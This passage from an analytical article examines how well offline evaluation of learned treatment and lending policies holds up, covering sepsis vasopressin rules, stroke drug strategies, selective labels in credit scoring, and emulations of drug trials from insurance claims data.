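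| Deep Q-network (learned) | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| Conservative Q-learning (learned) | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 | 0.31 |
| Maximum dose for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Implicit Q-learning (learned) | −5.83 | −0.51 | 0.34 |

The clinicians' average was −4.39. Weighted importance sampling ranked random treatment above their care and above three of the four learned policies. The two top-scoring policies almost never made the same choice as a clinician, so very few patients can have contributed to their scores.

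The doubly robust estimates are no more believable. They rank every policy far above the clinicians, with giving everyone the maximum dose in second place. Luo and colleagues attribute this to errors in both of the estimator's models, one of clinicians' behaviour and one of outcomes.

They also found that the behaviour model made its largest errors where it predicted the smallest probabilities. The weights divide by those probabilities, so the least reliable predictions had the most influence. Calibration, a standard correction that brings predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies, did not help. It made the largest weights even larger, and some naive policies still scored higher than the clinicians.

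The choice of reward changed which method won. The deep Q-network had the most wins with the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning had the most with a reward for survival. With a reward based on organ failure, imitating clinicians won more often than any form of reinforcement learning. A developer could truthfully report any one of these results, and a regulator who saw only that result would not know that the other rewards produced different winners.

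Luo and colleagues still think the approach has promise. Conservative Q-learning beat imitation on nearly every measure in a group of patients whose risk of death fell quickly but erratically. But this was one of 12 groups, and with so many comparisons some good results will occur by chance. Luo later used naive policies to help choose an estimator for a study of insulin dosing (*Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, 2025). The learned policies performed about as well as clinicians, which is a more modest and believable claim than the AI Clinician's.

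### Why OVISS is a stronger case

The OVISS vasopressin study improves on this earlier work. It used four datasets with 14,453 patients in total. The researchers trained the rule on one dataset and tested it on the other three, which covered 3,056 patients from Boston, 6,251 from 18 hospitals in Pennsylvania and 910 from 208 hospitals across the country. They also estimated the association with death directly instead of relying only on a reward, and tested how far hidden confounding might explain that association.

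The decision is simpler too, because the rule can start vasopressin only once. Clinicians started it in the recommended hour in 338 patients. Based on the study's counts, roughly another 500 patients neither received the drug nor had a recommendation to start it. At most about 850 of the 10,217 outside patients (8%) therefore had care that matched the rule throughout, a much larger share than the 25 of 3,855 in the earlier sepsis study. But only the 338 provide evidence about starting the drug at the recommended time, and the rule would start it in 8,884 patients.

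In the combined analysis, the rule scored 31 points of reward higher than the clinicians. Among the 628 held-out patients from the Californian hospitals, the difference was 15 points, with a 95% interval from −48 to 129.

The points are hard to interpret. Kalimouttou and colleagues also report a difference for each of the five parts of the reward, ranging from 25 for lactate to 35 for norepinephrine dose. These add up to 149, so they cannot be shares of the overall difference of 31 points. A regulator would need to know the scale of each difference before interpreting it.

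The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care doctors, shows how hourly points for survival can offset the penalty for death. Patients earned a point for every hour they survived and lost 20 for dying. A patient well enough to move to an ordinary ward after 24 hours would therefore get the same survival credit as one who died after 44. The reward also included improvements over the next few hours, which the learning method already accounts for, so it may have counted some twice.

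The odds ratio for death, 0.81, avoids these problems because its outcome does not depend on the reward. It was similar across the outside datasets. When the researchers added characteristics of the hospital and intensive-care unit in the Pennsylvania data, the odds ratio became 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01, and was no longer statistically significant.

### Tests for confounding in OVISS

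Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46 for the mortality result, so a fairly weak unrecorded factor could account for the whole association. The same calculation for the upper confidence limit, 0.91, gives about 1.27, so an even weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant. The Bottom Line lists several things that doctors consider but the model lacked, including heart ultrasound, the patient's response to fluids and how quickly colour returns to the skin after pressure.

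The study also included two falsification tests, a form of negative control. In the first, the outcome was whether a patient died in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour. Care that matched the rule had no significant association with this outcome (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). The test could catch some errors in the analysis, but it is nearly useless for detecting confounding. For example, draining an abscess changes a patient's risk of death but doesn't make death more likely in an odd-numbered hour than in an even-numbered one, so a badly confounded study would pass the test.

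For the second test, the researchers replaced the learned rule with one that started vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock in every patient. The fixed rule had no significant association with mortality either (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This test is more useful than the first, because an analysis that made any early use of the drug look beneficial would probably have failed it. But nobody knows that the true effect of starting at two hours is zero. If the OVISS finding that earlier treatment helps is correct, a fixed early start might also help some patients.

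The learned rule also did better than three simple rules, which started vasopressin at a high lactate level, at a high dose of norepinephrine, or when blood pressure was still low after 12 hours. All three were associated with higher mortality than the clinicians' decisions, which suggests that the analysis would not rate just any rule above the clinicians. However, the simple rules start vasopressin only when patients are very ill or have been in shock for a long time, while the learned rule often starts it earlier. If the adjustment for severity was incomplete, the simple rules would look worse than they are, and the learned rule could look better than it is.

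Changing the analysis weakened the result. With an hourly discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, which reduces the value of a reward a day later from 79% to 29%, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). With two-hour blocks or equal weights for the parts of the reward, the results were not statistically significant. These findings do not rule out the effect, since the interval still includes 0.81. But there is no obvious clinical reason to prefer one-hour blocks and these particular weights, and a regulator should want a result that also holds under other choices.

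The Bottom Line also notes that the researchers did not make clear how many extreme weights they had capped, and gave no data on how accurately their model predicted clinicians' decisions. The learning method could also choose actions that had never occurred in similar patients, with no penalty. A regulator could settle these questions by asking for the files. Outside researchers currently cannot, because the data are not available, according to the paper's data-sharing statement.

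### A drug for 87% of patients

The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the outside patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. It would have given the drug to at least 6,500 people who never received it. In the group of 208 hospitals, the figures were 89% and 20%.

Such a large gap could mean that doctors greatly underuse vasopressin, or it could be a by-product of how the researchers set up the problem. Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained a policy that decided only whether to put a patient on a breathing tube. It did so noticeably more often than clinicians. The policy had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and a tube was the only care it could choose. When they let it choose fluids and vasopressors as well, the excess disappeared. The OVISS rule could also recommend only one treatment. Nobody has shown that this explains its recommendations,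 but Kalimouttou and colleagues could test this by adding fluids and norepinephrine doses to the available actions.

The Bottom Line reports that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis, including the large VASST and VANISH trials, found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney function. In OVISS, patients whose care matched the rule had about half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy such as dialysis (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). Since the drug had little measured effect on the kidneys, such a large and precise benefit from choosing when to start it looks more like leftover confounding than a treatment effect.

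The trials did not test this rule, though, and a drug with no average benefit could still help if doctors chose the right patients and the right moment. Kalimouttou and colleagues note that the VASST subgroup with less severe shock appeared to do better on vasopressin, but the evidence that the effect differed by severity was weak (p = 0.10). The subgroup result is a reasonable argument for a new trial of earlier treatment.

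A pilot trial called CASPER randomises patients to start the drug earlier or at the standard time, but it does not test the learned rule. If the early group did better, hospitals would have a reason to start the drug sooner, but they still would not know whether software should choose when to start it. That would require a trial comparing the learned rule with both a simple early start and usual care.

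### A stroke reward that measured severity

OVISS has a small E-value, but a policy with a large one isn't necessarily much safer to approve. Kihun Rhee gives an example in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*. The main analysis used 44,894 of the 129,033 stroke patients in a Korean registry. Rhee used five types of learning software to choose among six drug strategies, such as two antiplatelet drugs, or an anticoagulant with a statin, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, measured from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death) and divided by six, with more disability giving a lower reward.

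Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimated that the main policy's value was 0.0069 higher than that of the doctors' policy. When Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first three days, the estimated gain rose to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37.

That E-value is nearly as high as the one for smoking and lung cancer, but the gain of 0.0101 in the stroke study is tiny. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so the gain is about 6% of a point.

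The E-value is high because of an unusual conversion. Rhee, who describes the conversion as approximate, divided the gain by its standard error and treated the result as the logarithm of a risk ratio. With this method, a trivial effect can have an enormous E-value if it is estimated precisely enough. The usual conversion instead divides the gain by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. If that were two points on the disability scale, the E-value would be about 1.2. A regulator should therefore ask how a developer calculated an E-value before relying on it.

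Rhee's own objection to the result is that the reward, disability at three months, depends heavily on how severe the stroke was to begin with. A model that used only facts from before treatment explained 70% of the variation in disability. The reward therefore mostly measures severity, and differences in severity can appear as treatment effects in the estimate. Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding. An E-value does not cover it, because severity is in the records.

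Rhee tested for the problem by subtracting each patient's predicted disability from their actual disability. The adjusted reward measures whether patients did better or worse than expected. Rhee then adjusted the penalty for early deterioration in the same way.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| The same, adjusted | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
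| With penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| The same, both parts adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
| The same, adjusted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

All three gains shrank, and none of the adjusted gains differs significantly from zero. When Rhee adjusted the disability score but not the penalty, the gain of 0.0101 became a loss of 0.0065.

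Two analyses that did not use reinforcement learning also found little evidence of an effect. In one, the effect estimated by a separate model shrank by 75% after the same adjustment. In the other, no drug strategy was significantly associated with fewer repeat strokes. Rhee also tried an instrumental variable and a comparison of trends over time, but the data did not satisfy the assumptions of either.

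### Could the adjustment remove a real benefit?

Doctors choose drugs partly based on a patient's condition on arrival, so a model that predicts disability from that condition may also capture some of the benefit of the drugs such patients usually receive. Subtracting its prediction could then remove part of a real treatment effect. Rhee estimated the loss at 24% to 26% using partly simulated data, and at no more than 27% with a more cautious method. Correcting for a 27% loss raises the adjusted three-month gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still less than 3% of a point on the disability scale.

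The objection is also weaker because two policies that start with the same patients have the same average predicted disability, so subtracting it changes both values by the same amount. If the policies are worth −0.44 and −0.45 and the average prediction is −0.45, the adjusted values are 0.01 and 0, and the difference is still 0.01. The adjustment therefore cannot remove a real difference between two fixed policies, and a perfect estimator would report the same gain before and after it.

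The fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025 therefore suggests that the estimator had not properly separated severity from treatment. The test is imperfect because Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and the prediction model used 743 features while the policies used only 421. A developer could run a better test by keeping the policy fixed and predicting outcomes only from information in the policy's starting state. If the estimated gain still changed substantially, a regulator would have good reason not to rely on it.

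The same check might have explained the AI Clinician's no-drug score. Patients who needed neither fluids nor vasopressors mostly had a good outlook on arrival. Their survival would have been much less impressive when compared with their own predicted outcomes.

Importance sampling was inconclusive for stroke because the effective sample size was only 0.21%, equivalent to about 94 of the 44,894 patients. Rhee attributes this to treatments that doctors rarely prescribed, such as an anticoagulant without a statin, which 2.5% of patients received. A long sequence of decisions cannot be the cause, since there were only two. The learning software's own estimates would have been a misleading substitute, because across about 450 training runs they were between five and 131 times as high as those from FQE.

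The adjusted results do not rule out that software could improve stroke care, because the specialist hospitals studied had little room for improvement. They followed guidelines closely, and more than 80% of their patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, already received an anticoagulant. Rhee found signs that the choice of drugs matters more after severe strokes, with an estimated effect 4.6 times as large as after mild ones, and proposes that a trial examine patients with severe strokes separately.

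## Lending records, where rejected applicants have no outcome

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan, whereas hospital records usually contain an outcome for every patient, whichever treatment the patient received. Researchers call outcomes like the lender's selective labels, because an earlier decision determined which cases have one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

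### A cut-off leaves nothing to reweight

Suppose a lender's software approves everyone with a credit score of at least 660 and nobody else. Even if the lender stores every input, overlap fails completely below 660, and importance sampling has no loans there to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues more generally that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail when outcomes are missing for rejected cases, even if the data include every relevant factor.

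The problem arises only when the new policy would approve applicants the old one rejected. If the lender wants to raise the cut-off to 680, everyone the new policy would approve has already had a loan, so the lender can count their defaults.

The gap in recorded outcomes can be large. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examines the 2014 records of LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub funded 223,102 of about 1.84 million applications, and the lowest credit score among the funded ones was 662. About two-thirds of the declined applications, or more than a million, had scores below that.

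### One thousand applicants

A lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them (5%) defaulted. A new policy would approve the same 600 plus 100 of the applicants the lender rejected. Anywhere from none to all of those 100 could default, so the new policy would have between 30 and 130 defaults on 700 loans, a default rate of 4.3% to 18.6%.

Any narrower answer depends on an assumption about the 100.

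| Assumption about the extra 100 | Defaults among them | Default rate of the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 | 4.3% to 18.6% |
| They repay as often as the approved 600 | 5 | 5.0% |
| Risk keeps rising below the cut-off as it does above it | 8 | 5.4% |
| Their risk is one to two times that trend | 8 to 16 | 5.4% to 6.6% |

The overall default rate can also hide losses on the extra loans. Suppose a repaid loan earns €100 and a default costs €900. If 15 of the extra 100 loans default, the new policy's overall default rate is only 6.4%, but the extra loans lose €5,000. A regulator should therefore ask for a separate estimate for the people whose decision would change.

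### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long used reject inference, which assigns outcomes to rejected applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares several versions. The crudest counts every rejected applicant as a default. Another trains a model on approved applicants and uses it to label the rejected ones, which assumes that the same pattern holds below the cut-off. Parcelling divides rejected applicants into score bands and gives each band a default rate, which the lender can set higher than the rate for approved applicants with similar scores. The lender has to choose how much higher and cannot check that choice against its records.

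The Heckman model estimates approval and repayment together and allows unrecorded factors to influence both. To do this, it assumes a statistical form for those factors, such as a normal distribution.

Another approach uses a shadow variable, a characteristic that predicts repayment but did not itself influence approval. Bücker re-examined an analysis of this kind that he had co-written in 2013. The data came from a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The original analysis used months at the current address as the shadow variable because it had almost no bearing on approval. Bücker found that it had almost no bearing on repayment either, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. The original analysis estimated that a good risk had 939 times the odds of acceptance of a bad one, but Bücker's reanalysis gave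 a range of about 1.6 to 630,000 for that ratio.

None of the other 12 characteristics on the bank's scorecard would have worked, and Bücker proves that this follows from how the scorecard is built. A lender that builds its scorecard to predict default will use any characteristic that helps, so a characteristic it ignores has no predictive value for that kind of scorecard. An ignored characteristic could still predict default if the scorecard is too simple to use it fully. For example, a linear scorecard would miss a risk that is high at both extremes of a characteristic and low in the middle.

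### Lenient loan officers and applicants near the cut-off

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some human decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to loan officers at random, and the most lenient officer approves 750 of her 1,000. To evaluate a policy with a 70% approval rate, an analyst takes her 750 borrowers, removes the 50 that the policy ranks as riskiest and calculates the default rate among the remaining 700. The analyst can then compare this rate with that of an officer who approved 700.

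The policy might have approved some applicants she rejected, so the 700 are not necessarily the people it would have picked from the full 1,000. Reporting the default rate as a range can allow for this. If she approved 680 of the policy's 700 choices and 40 of those 680 defaulted, the policy's default rate is between 5.7% (40 of 700, if none of the other 20 would have defaulted) and 8.6% (60 of 700, if all 20 would have).

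This is much more informative than the range in the first example. But, as with the doctors on a rota, applicants must be assigned to officers at random, and the officers must not affect repayment in other ways, such as by giving borrowers longer to repay. Even then, a policy that lends far more freely than any officer remains mostly untested. An automated lender may have no officers to compare, but a past change in its cut-off could provide similar evidence if applicants and the economy stayed much the same.

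Researchers can also compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who should be nearly alike. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes studies in Kenya and Malawi that used this comparison to estimate how digital loans affected households. The comparison works for household finances because researchers can survey people on both sides of the cut-off.

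Off-policy evaluation does not work directly for repayment below the score cut-off, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay. An analyst can only extend the trend in default rates from above the cut-off. If default rates in successive score bands rise from 2% to 4% to 6% as the cut-off approaches, 8% is a reasonable guess for the first band below it, but guesses for lower bands are less reliable. Loans that staff approved by overriding the cut-off are a poor check on these guesses, because staff probably had a particular reason to trust those applicants.

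### Limits on how different the rejected can be

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) replaces the single guess with a range, much as sensitivity models for hidden confounding do in medicine. The analyst assumes that applicants without a loan would default at no more than some multiple of the rate for borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. The last row of the table above uses a multiple of two.

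They applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded about a third of them. With a multiple of one, a credit score they built for the test had an AUC of 0.637. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With a multiple of 1.5, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705.

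The method does not solve the problem of a fixed cut-off, because below it there is no recorded default rate to multiply.

Rambachan and colleagues also point out a source of hidden confounding that remains even if software makes every decision. A loan is made only if the applicant accepts the offer, and some applicants decline because another bank offered better terms. They may well be safer than those who accept, and the first bank may never learn about the other offer.

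Applicants' repayment records on other loans can partly replace the missing outcomes. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) infers how rejected mortgage applicants would have performed from whether they fell behind on any other kind of loan within 24 months. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one other loan product on their credit report. The method assumes that falling behind on a credit card or car loan is as informative about mortgage performance for rejected applicants as for approved ones. This assumption may be wrong, since the rejected applicants were not also paying the new mortgage.

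### Lending at random to find out

The most direct solution is to approve some applicants at random. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, did this for 1,967 applications, including many it would normally have rejected. Kozodoi and colleagues used these loans to check offline estimates. Of these applicants, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had approved in the usual way.

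Kozodoi and colleagues trained scorecards on ordinary approved applicants and estimated the scorecards' performance in four ways. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) difference between each estimate and the result in the random sample. The first measure is the bad-loan rate if the lender approved the safest 20% to 40% of applicants. Its true value was about 24%.

| Offline estimate | Error in bad-loan rate | Error in AUC |
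|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants only | 3.6 points | 0.123 |
| Reweighting | 3.2 points | 0.128 |
| Doubly robust | 11.7 points | not available |
| Rejected applicants included, with simulated outcomes | 1.3 points | 0.011 |

The doubly robust estimator's error was more than three times the error from ignoring rejected applicants. Its usual guarantee does not apply when one group has no outcomes, and Kozodoi and colleagues had to adapt the estimator before they could use it for credit scoring. They also attribute the error to the difficulty of modelling outcomes from 2,409 characteristics.

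The most accurate method, which they developed, takes each rejected applicant's predicted risk from an existing scorecard and randomly assigns a default with that probability. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Its accuracy is encouraging, but it relies on the old scorecard being roughly right about people the lender never lent to. In the 1,000-applicant example, a predicted risk of 8% for the rejected applicants would produce default rates mostly between 4.7% and 6.2%. That spread reflects only the randomness of the draws, so it would be no wider if the 8% were badly wrong.

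Some of the error in these estimates may also come from a change in who applied. Approved applicants made up 69% of the ordinary data, so even if every rejected applicant had been a bad risk, the share of bad risks would have been 58%, not the 66% in the random sample. The random sample must therefore have come from a riskier mix of applicants, which would fit Monedo's historical approval rate of 20% to 40%.

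About 1,300 of the random loans went bad. To calculate profit, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and a loss of half the amount owed on default. Under those assumptions, the experiment would have lost about $80 a loan, or $158,000 in total. They estimate that their evaluation method could add $29 of profit per loan by helping a lender choose a better approval rate. If an experiment added the same profit per loan, it would recover its loss after about 5,400 loans. This calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers who fell behind.

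A lender can reduce the cost by experimenting only where its decisions might change. Suppose the lender in the first example had 10,000 applicants, and the new policy would approve 1,000 that the old one rejected. If the lender approved 400 of those 1,000 at random and 32 (8%) defaulted, each of the 400 would get a weight of 2.5, and the estimated default rate for the whole policy would be 5.4%, plus or minus about 0.4 points. Because the lender would have set the approval probabilities itself, there would be no doubt about overlap or hidden confounding for these applicants.

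Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, presents a method for choosing which missing outcomes to recover when the concern is a model's largest errors. In a test that hid known repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the remaining uncertainty when the method was used to choose them, and 16% when they were chosen at random. However, the method applies only to outcomes that already exist somewhere, such as in another lender's files, so it can't recover outcomes for applicants who never got a loan.

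### Loan sizes and prices

The same gap affects credit limits and interest rates. A borrower who repaid €500 might not have repaid €5,000, and someone who accepted a loan at 10% might have refused it at 15%. A lender that always sets terms by formula has no record of similar people with different terms.

Björkegren and colleagues worked with a Nigerian lender that randomised both approval and loan size. Of the 46,937 people in the trial, half got approval whatever their credit score, unless the application raised a fraud warning. The lender also set each approved applicant's first loan limit at random, from about $2.75 to $35.75, so a default cost little. Among the 1,618 people the researchers surveyed, 7% of loans ended in default and 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once.

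The trial measured the effect on borrowers, not the lender's profit. Automatic approval improved a measure of well-being by 0.28 standard deviations among people whose scores were too low for normal approval, while larger first loans made no significant difference. A policy could therefore score badly on repayment and still benefit applicants, or the reverse. A regulator needs to know whether the policy value measures the outcome for the lender or for the applicant.

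Recent work on prices relies more on simulation. *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tests estimators on synthetic travel insurance customers who received prices at random with known probabilities. *JUBILEE* (2026) provides a benchmark for OPE in debt collection. Neither can show how real borrowers would respond to a higher rate.

### Borrowers who adapt to the rule

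A new lending rule can also change how applicants behave. Suppose a lender starts approving anyone with €2,000 in savings, because 4% of such borrowers in its records defaulted. Some applicants with less might borrow from relatives to reach €2,000. If they make up a quarter of those approved and 10% of them default, the overall default rate is 5.5%. The lender could not have learned this from its old records, because applicants had no reason to reach €2,000 before the rule existed.

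*Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate such responses. The lender records each application as first submitted, gives rejected applicants a few suggested changes and lets them apply again. The changes people make reveal how much effort they will put in to gain approval, and the analyst can use this to predict how they would respond to a different rule. The method assumes that applicants consider only the suggested changes and that their sensitivity to the effort follows a particular statistical distribution. It also assumes that unrecorded influences on repayment are unrelated to the changes, which would be false for the borrowed savings.

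*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) examines the case where applicants respond to each published model and the lender sees outcomes only for those it accepts. A lender that retrains on its approved borrowers therefore learns from people its previous model both selected and influenced.

### When missing outcomes hide unequal treatment

Suppose the original 1,000 applicants belonged to two groups of 500. The lender approved 400 from group A, of whom 20 defaulted, and 200 from group B, of whom 10 defaulted. The default rate among approved applicants is 5% in both groups, so the lender's decisions may look even-handed.

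One common test of fairness is whether people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. In group A, 380 borrowers repaid and 100 applicants have no outcome, so the lender approved between 79% and 100% of those who would have repaid. In group B, 190 repaid and 300 have no outcome. The range for this group is wider, from 39% to 100%, because the lender rejected a larger share of its applicants. The records are compatible with equal treatment, and also with the lender turning away most of group B's creditworthy applicants.

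Rambachan and colleagues compared their credit score's errors for applicants above and below the median income. Assuming no hidden confounding, the average squared error was 24% larger for the lower-income group. That difference could disappear only if applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. But the AUC was already almost the same in both groups (0.603 for higher incomes and 0.616 for lower). A lender could therefore show a gap between the groups or almost none, depending on which measure it reported.

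Models with similar overall accuracy can differ markedly in their predictions for individuals and in how they treat groups, as Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) note in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. A lender could therefore pick the fairest of several similarly accurate models, but it may pick the wrong one if it measures fairness only among approved borrowers.

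The group labels may also be uncertain. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a lender with 125,345 applicants, had to rely on estimates of race and gender. The lender could not make these estimates for some applicants because their names gave too little information.

Early rejections can also have lasting effects. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates lending in which an approved applicant's credit score can rise but a rejected applicant's score stays the same. A group that starts with low scores can therefore remain excluded, and an estimate based on a single round of applications would miss this.

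Random approvals can reveal unequal treatment, but only with enough people from each group. If 40 of the 400 random approvals in the earlier example went to a minority group with an 8% default rate, the estimate for that group would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A lender testing for fairness would need to approve a larger share of that group at random.

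## Offline estimates compared with randomised and live tests

Monedo's random loans let researchers compare offline estimates with what borrowers did. Drug research has many more comparisons of this kind, because companies run randomised trials of drugs that doctors also prescribe in ordinary care. Only a few exist for policies learned by software, and several of the offline estimates were wrong.

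### Thirty-two drug trials

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tested whether insurance claims data could reproduce the results of randomised trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes the project's attempts to emulate 30 finished trials and two that were still running.

For each trial, the researchers listed who could enrol, which treatments to compare, which outcome to count and how long to follow patients. They then looked for the nearest equivalents in three US claims databases. They used more than 100 recorded characteristics to match people starting one drug with people starting the other, and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes.

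The correlation between the trial and database results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 emulations closest to their trial's design and 0.53 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.83) for the other 16.

The table gives hazard ratios with 95% intervals for five of the pairs. A hazard ratio is the rate of bad outcomes in one group divided by the rate in the other.

| Trial | Trial result | Database estimate | Close emulation? |
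|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) | 0.82 (0.76 to 0.87) | Yes |
| CAROLINA (diabetes) | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.05) | Yes |
| ONTARGET (blood pressure) | 1.01 (0.94 to 1.09) | 0.83 (0.77 to 0.90) | Yes |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.87) | 1.02 (0.91 to 1.14) | No |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.90) | 1.13 (1.04 to 1.23) | No |

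Adjusting for recorded differences clearly helped in LEADER. Before matching, the claims data gave a hazard ratio of 0.57, which made the drug look more than three times as effective as it was in the trial.

The database estimate for the IMPACT trial went in the opposite direction from the trial's result. The trial required patients to stop their existing maintenance treatment when they enrolled, which the researchers could not replicate with claims data. The two studies may have measured different effects, and Wang and Schneeweiss say such differences are hard to separate from confounding and chance. Whatever the cause, a regulator who had relied on the claims data would have rejected a treatment that worked.

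The 0.93 probably overstates how well a close emulation predicts a trial, because the researchers defined "close" after seeing the results.

### What counts as agreement

A high correlation means only that trials with larger effects tended to have larger database estimates, so it could be perfect even if every database estimate were exaggerated. It can also depend on a few extreme results. Removing one or two possible outliers from RCT-DUPLICATE gave correlations between 0.44 and 0.86.

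The first of the project's three yes-or-no measures was whether both studies in a pair supported the same conclusion about statistical significance. In 75% of pairs, they did. That figure includes 19% with only partial agreement, where a database study could indicate that one drug was better although the trial was designed to show only that it was not meaningfully worse. ONTARGET counts as partial agreement, although the trial found no difference and the database study found a 17% reduction.

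The second measure was whether the database estimate fell inside the trial's 95% interval (66% did). The third was the standardised difference,

z = (θ_trial − θ_database) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_database),

where θ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio and σ its standard error. A pair agreed if z was between −1.96 and 1.96, as it was in 75% of cases.

These two measures are lenient when a trial is small. The researchers estimated a hazard ratio of 1.35 for PRONOUNCE, a trial of prostate cancer drugs, before its results came out. The trial reported 1.28, but its confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so a wide range of predictions would have passed. CAROLINA, the other trial predicted in advance, was a better test because its interval was narrower. Both predictions passed all three measures. However, neither trial found a clear difference between the drugs it compared, so the results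 do not show that claims data can predict a real benefit.

On average, the trial and database results were almost the same, but the spread of the differences is more useful to a regulator. The 95% range for a trial result ran from about 0.68 to 1.48 times the database estimate, so a database hazard ratio of 0.80 would be compatible with a trial result anywhere from 0.55 to 1.18. Some of this spread is chance variation in the trials, but the range is still much wider than the intervals the database studies reported for most of their estimates.

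Negative and positive controls poorly predicted which emulations would disagree with their trials. The researchers checked 35 outcomes whose effects they already roughly knew, and 29 came out as expected. Five of the six emulations with a failed control still agreed strongly with their trials.

### What a larger review found

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 pairs of emulated and randomised trials from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between the paired results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closer emulations. On average, the emulations showed no bias for or against the treatment, but in 18 pairs the two results differed by a factor of more than about 1.4. Nearly all the pairs concerned drugs, and only two came from intensive care.

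All of these emulations were done after the trial results had been reported. Researchers who know the results may make choices that reproduce them, or may not publish an emulation that doesn't. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration.

Wang, Tang and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier analysis by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first. The observational studies overstated the effect on mortality by a factor of 1.31 on average. An error of that size would make a treatment that did nothing appear to cut the risk of death by about 24%.

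Better study design may explain part of that difference, since the older studies did not set out to copy a particular trial. Immortal time bias is a common mistake. If an analyst counts patients as treated from the day they fall ill, anyone who dies before starting treatment is counted as untreated, and the treatment looks better than it is. A Swedish study that emulated IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis, found a mortality hazard ratio of 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the trial. Conventional analyses with timing errors reversed the association.

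This is encouraging for studies of when to start vasopressin, since IDEAL was also about timing. But IDEAL compared two simple strategies, not a rule for revising the decision every hour.

### Why a drug comparison is easier than a policy

A comparison of two drugs usually has to adjust for one decision, which drug the patient starts. If doctors regard the drugs as near substitutes, the two groups of patients may be similar, and each may include thousands of people.

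A policy that adjusts treatment repeatedly also responds to changes that earlier treatment helped cause, and problems with confounding and overlap can accumulate with each decision. The OVISS rule, which has not yet been tested in a trial, makes a decision every hour.

RCT-DUPLICATE also chose trials that suited its data. The insurance claims had to contain the treatments, outcomes and main confounders, and the database study had to be at least as statistically powerful as the trial. Three of the trials were still hard to replicate because treatment started in hospital, where claims do not record drugs. The researchers could follow patients only from their first prescription after discharge, so they missed early effects and anyone who died in hospital. Hospital records would fix that, but they bring back the problem that doctors don't record everything they see.

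Finally, learning software chooses a policy because it scores well on past data, and some of that score may be luck. Drug companies had already chosen the drugs in these trials for other reasons, so the accuracy of drug emulations is probably a best case for learned policies.

### A fractions tutor that did not deliver

A direct test comes from software that teaches fractions and chooses each student's next exercise. In *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) fitted a model of student learning to earlier data, used it to design an adaptive policy, and then simulated students under that policy and under a fixed curriculum.

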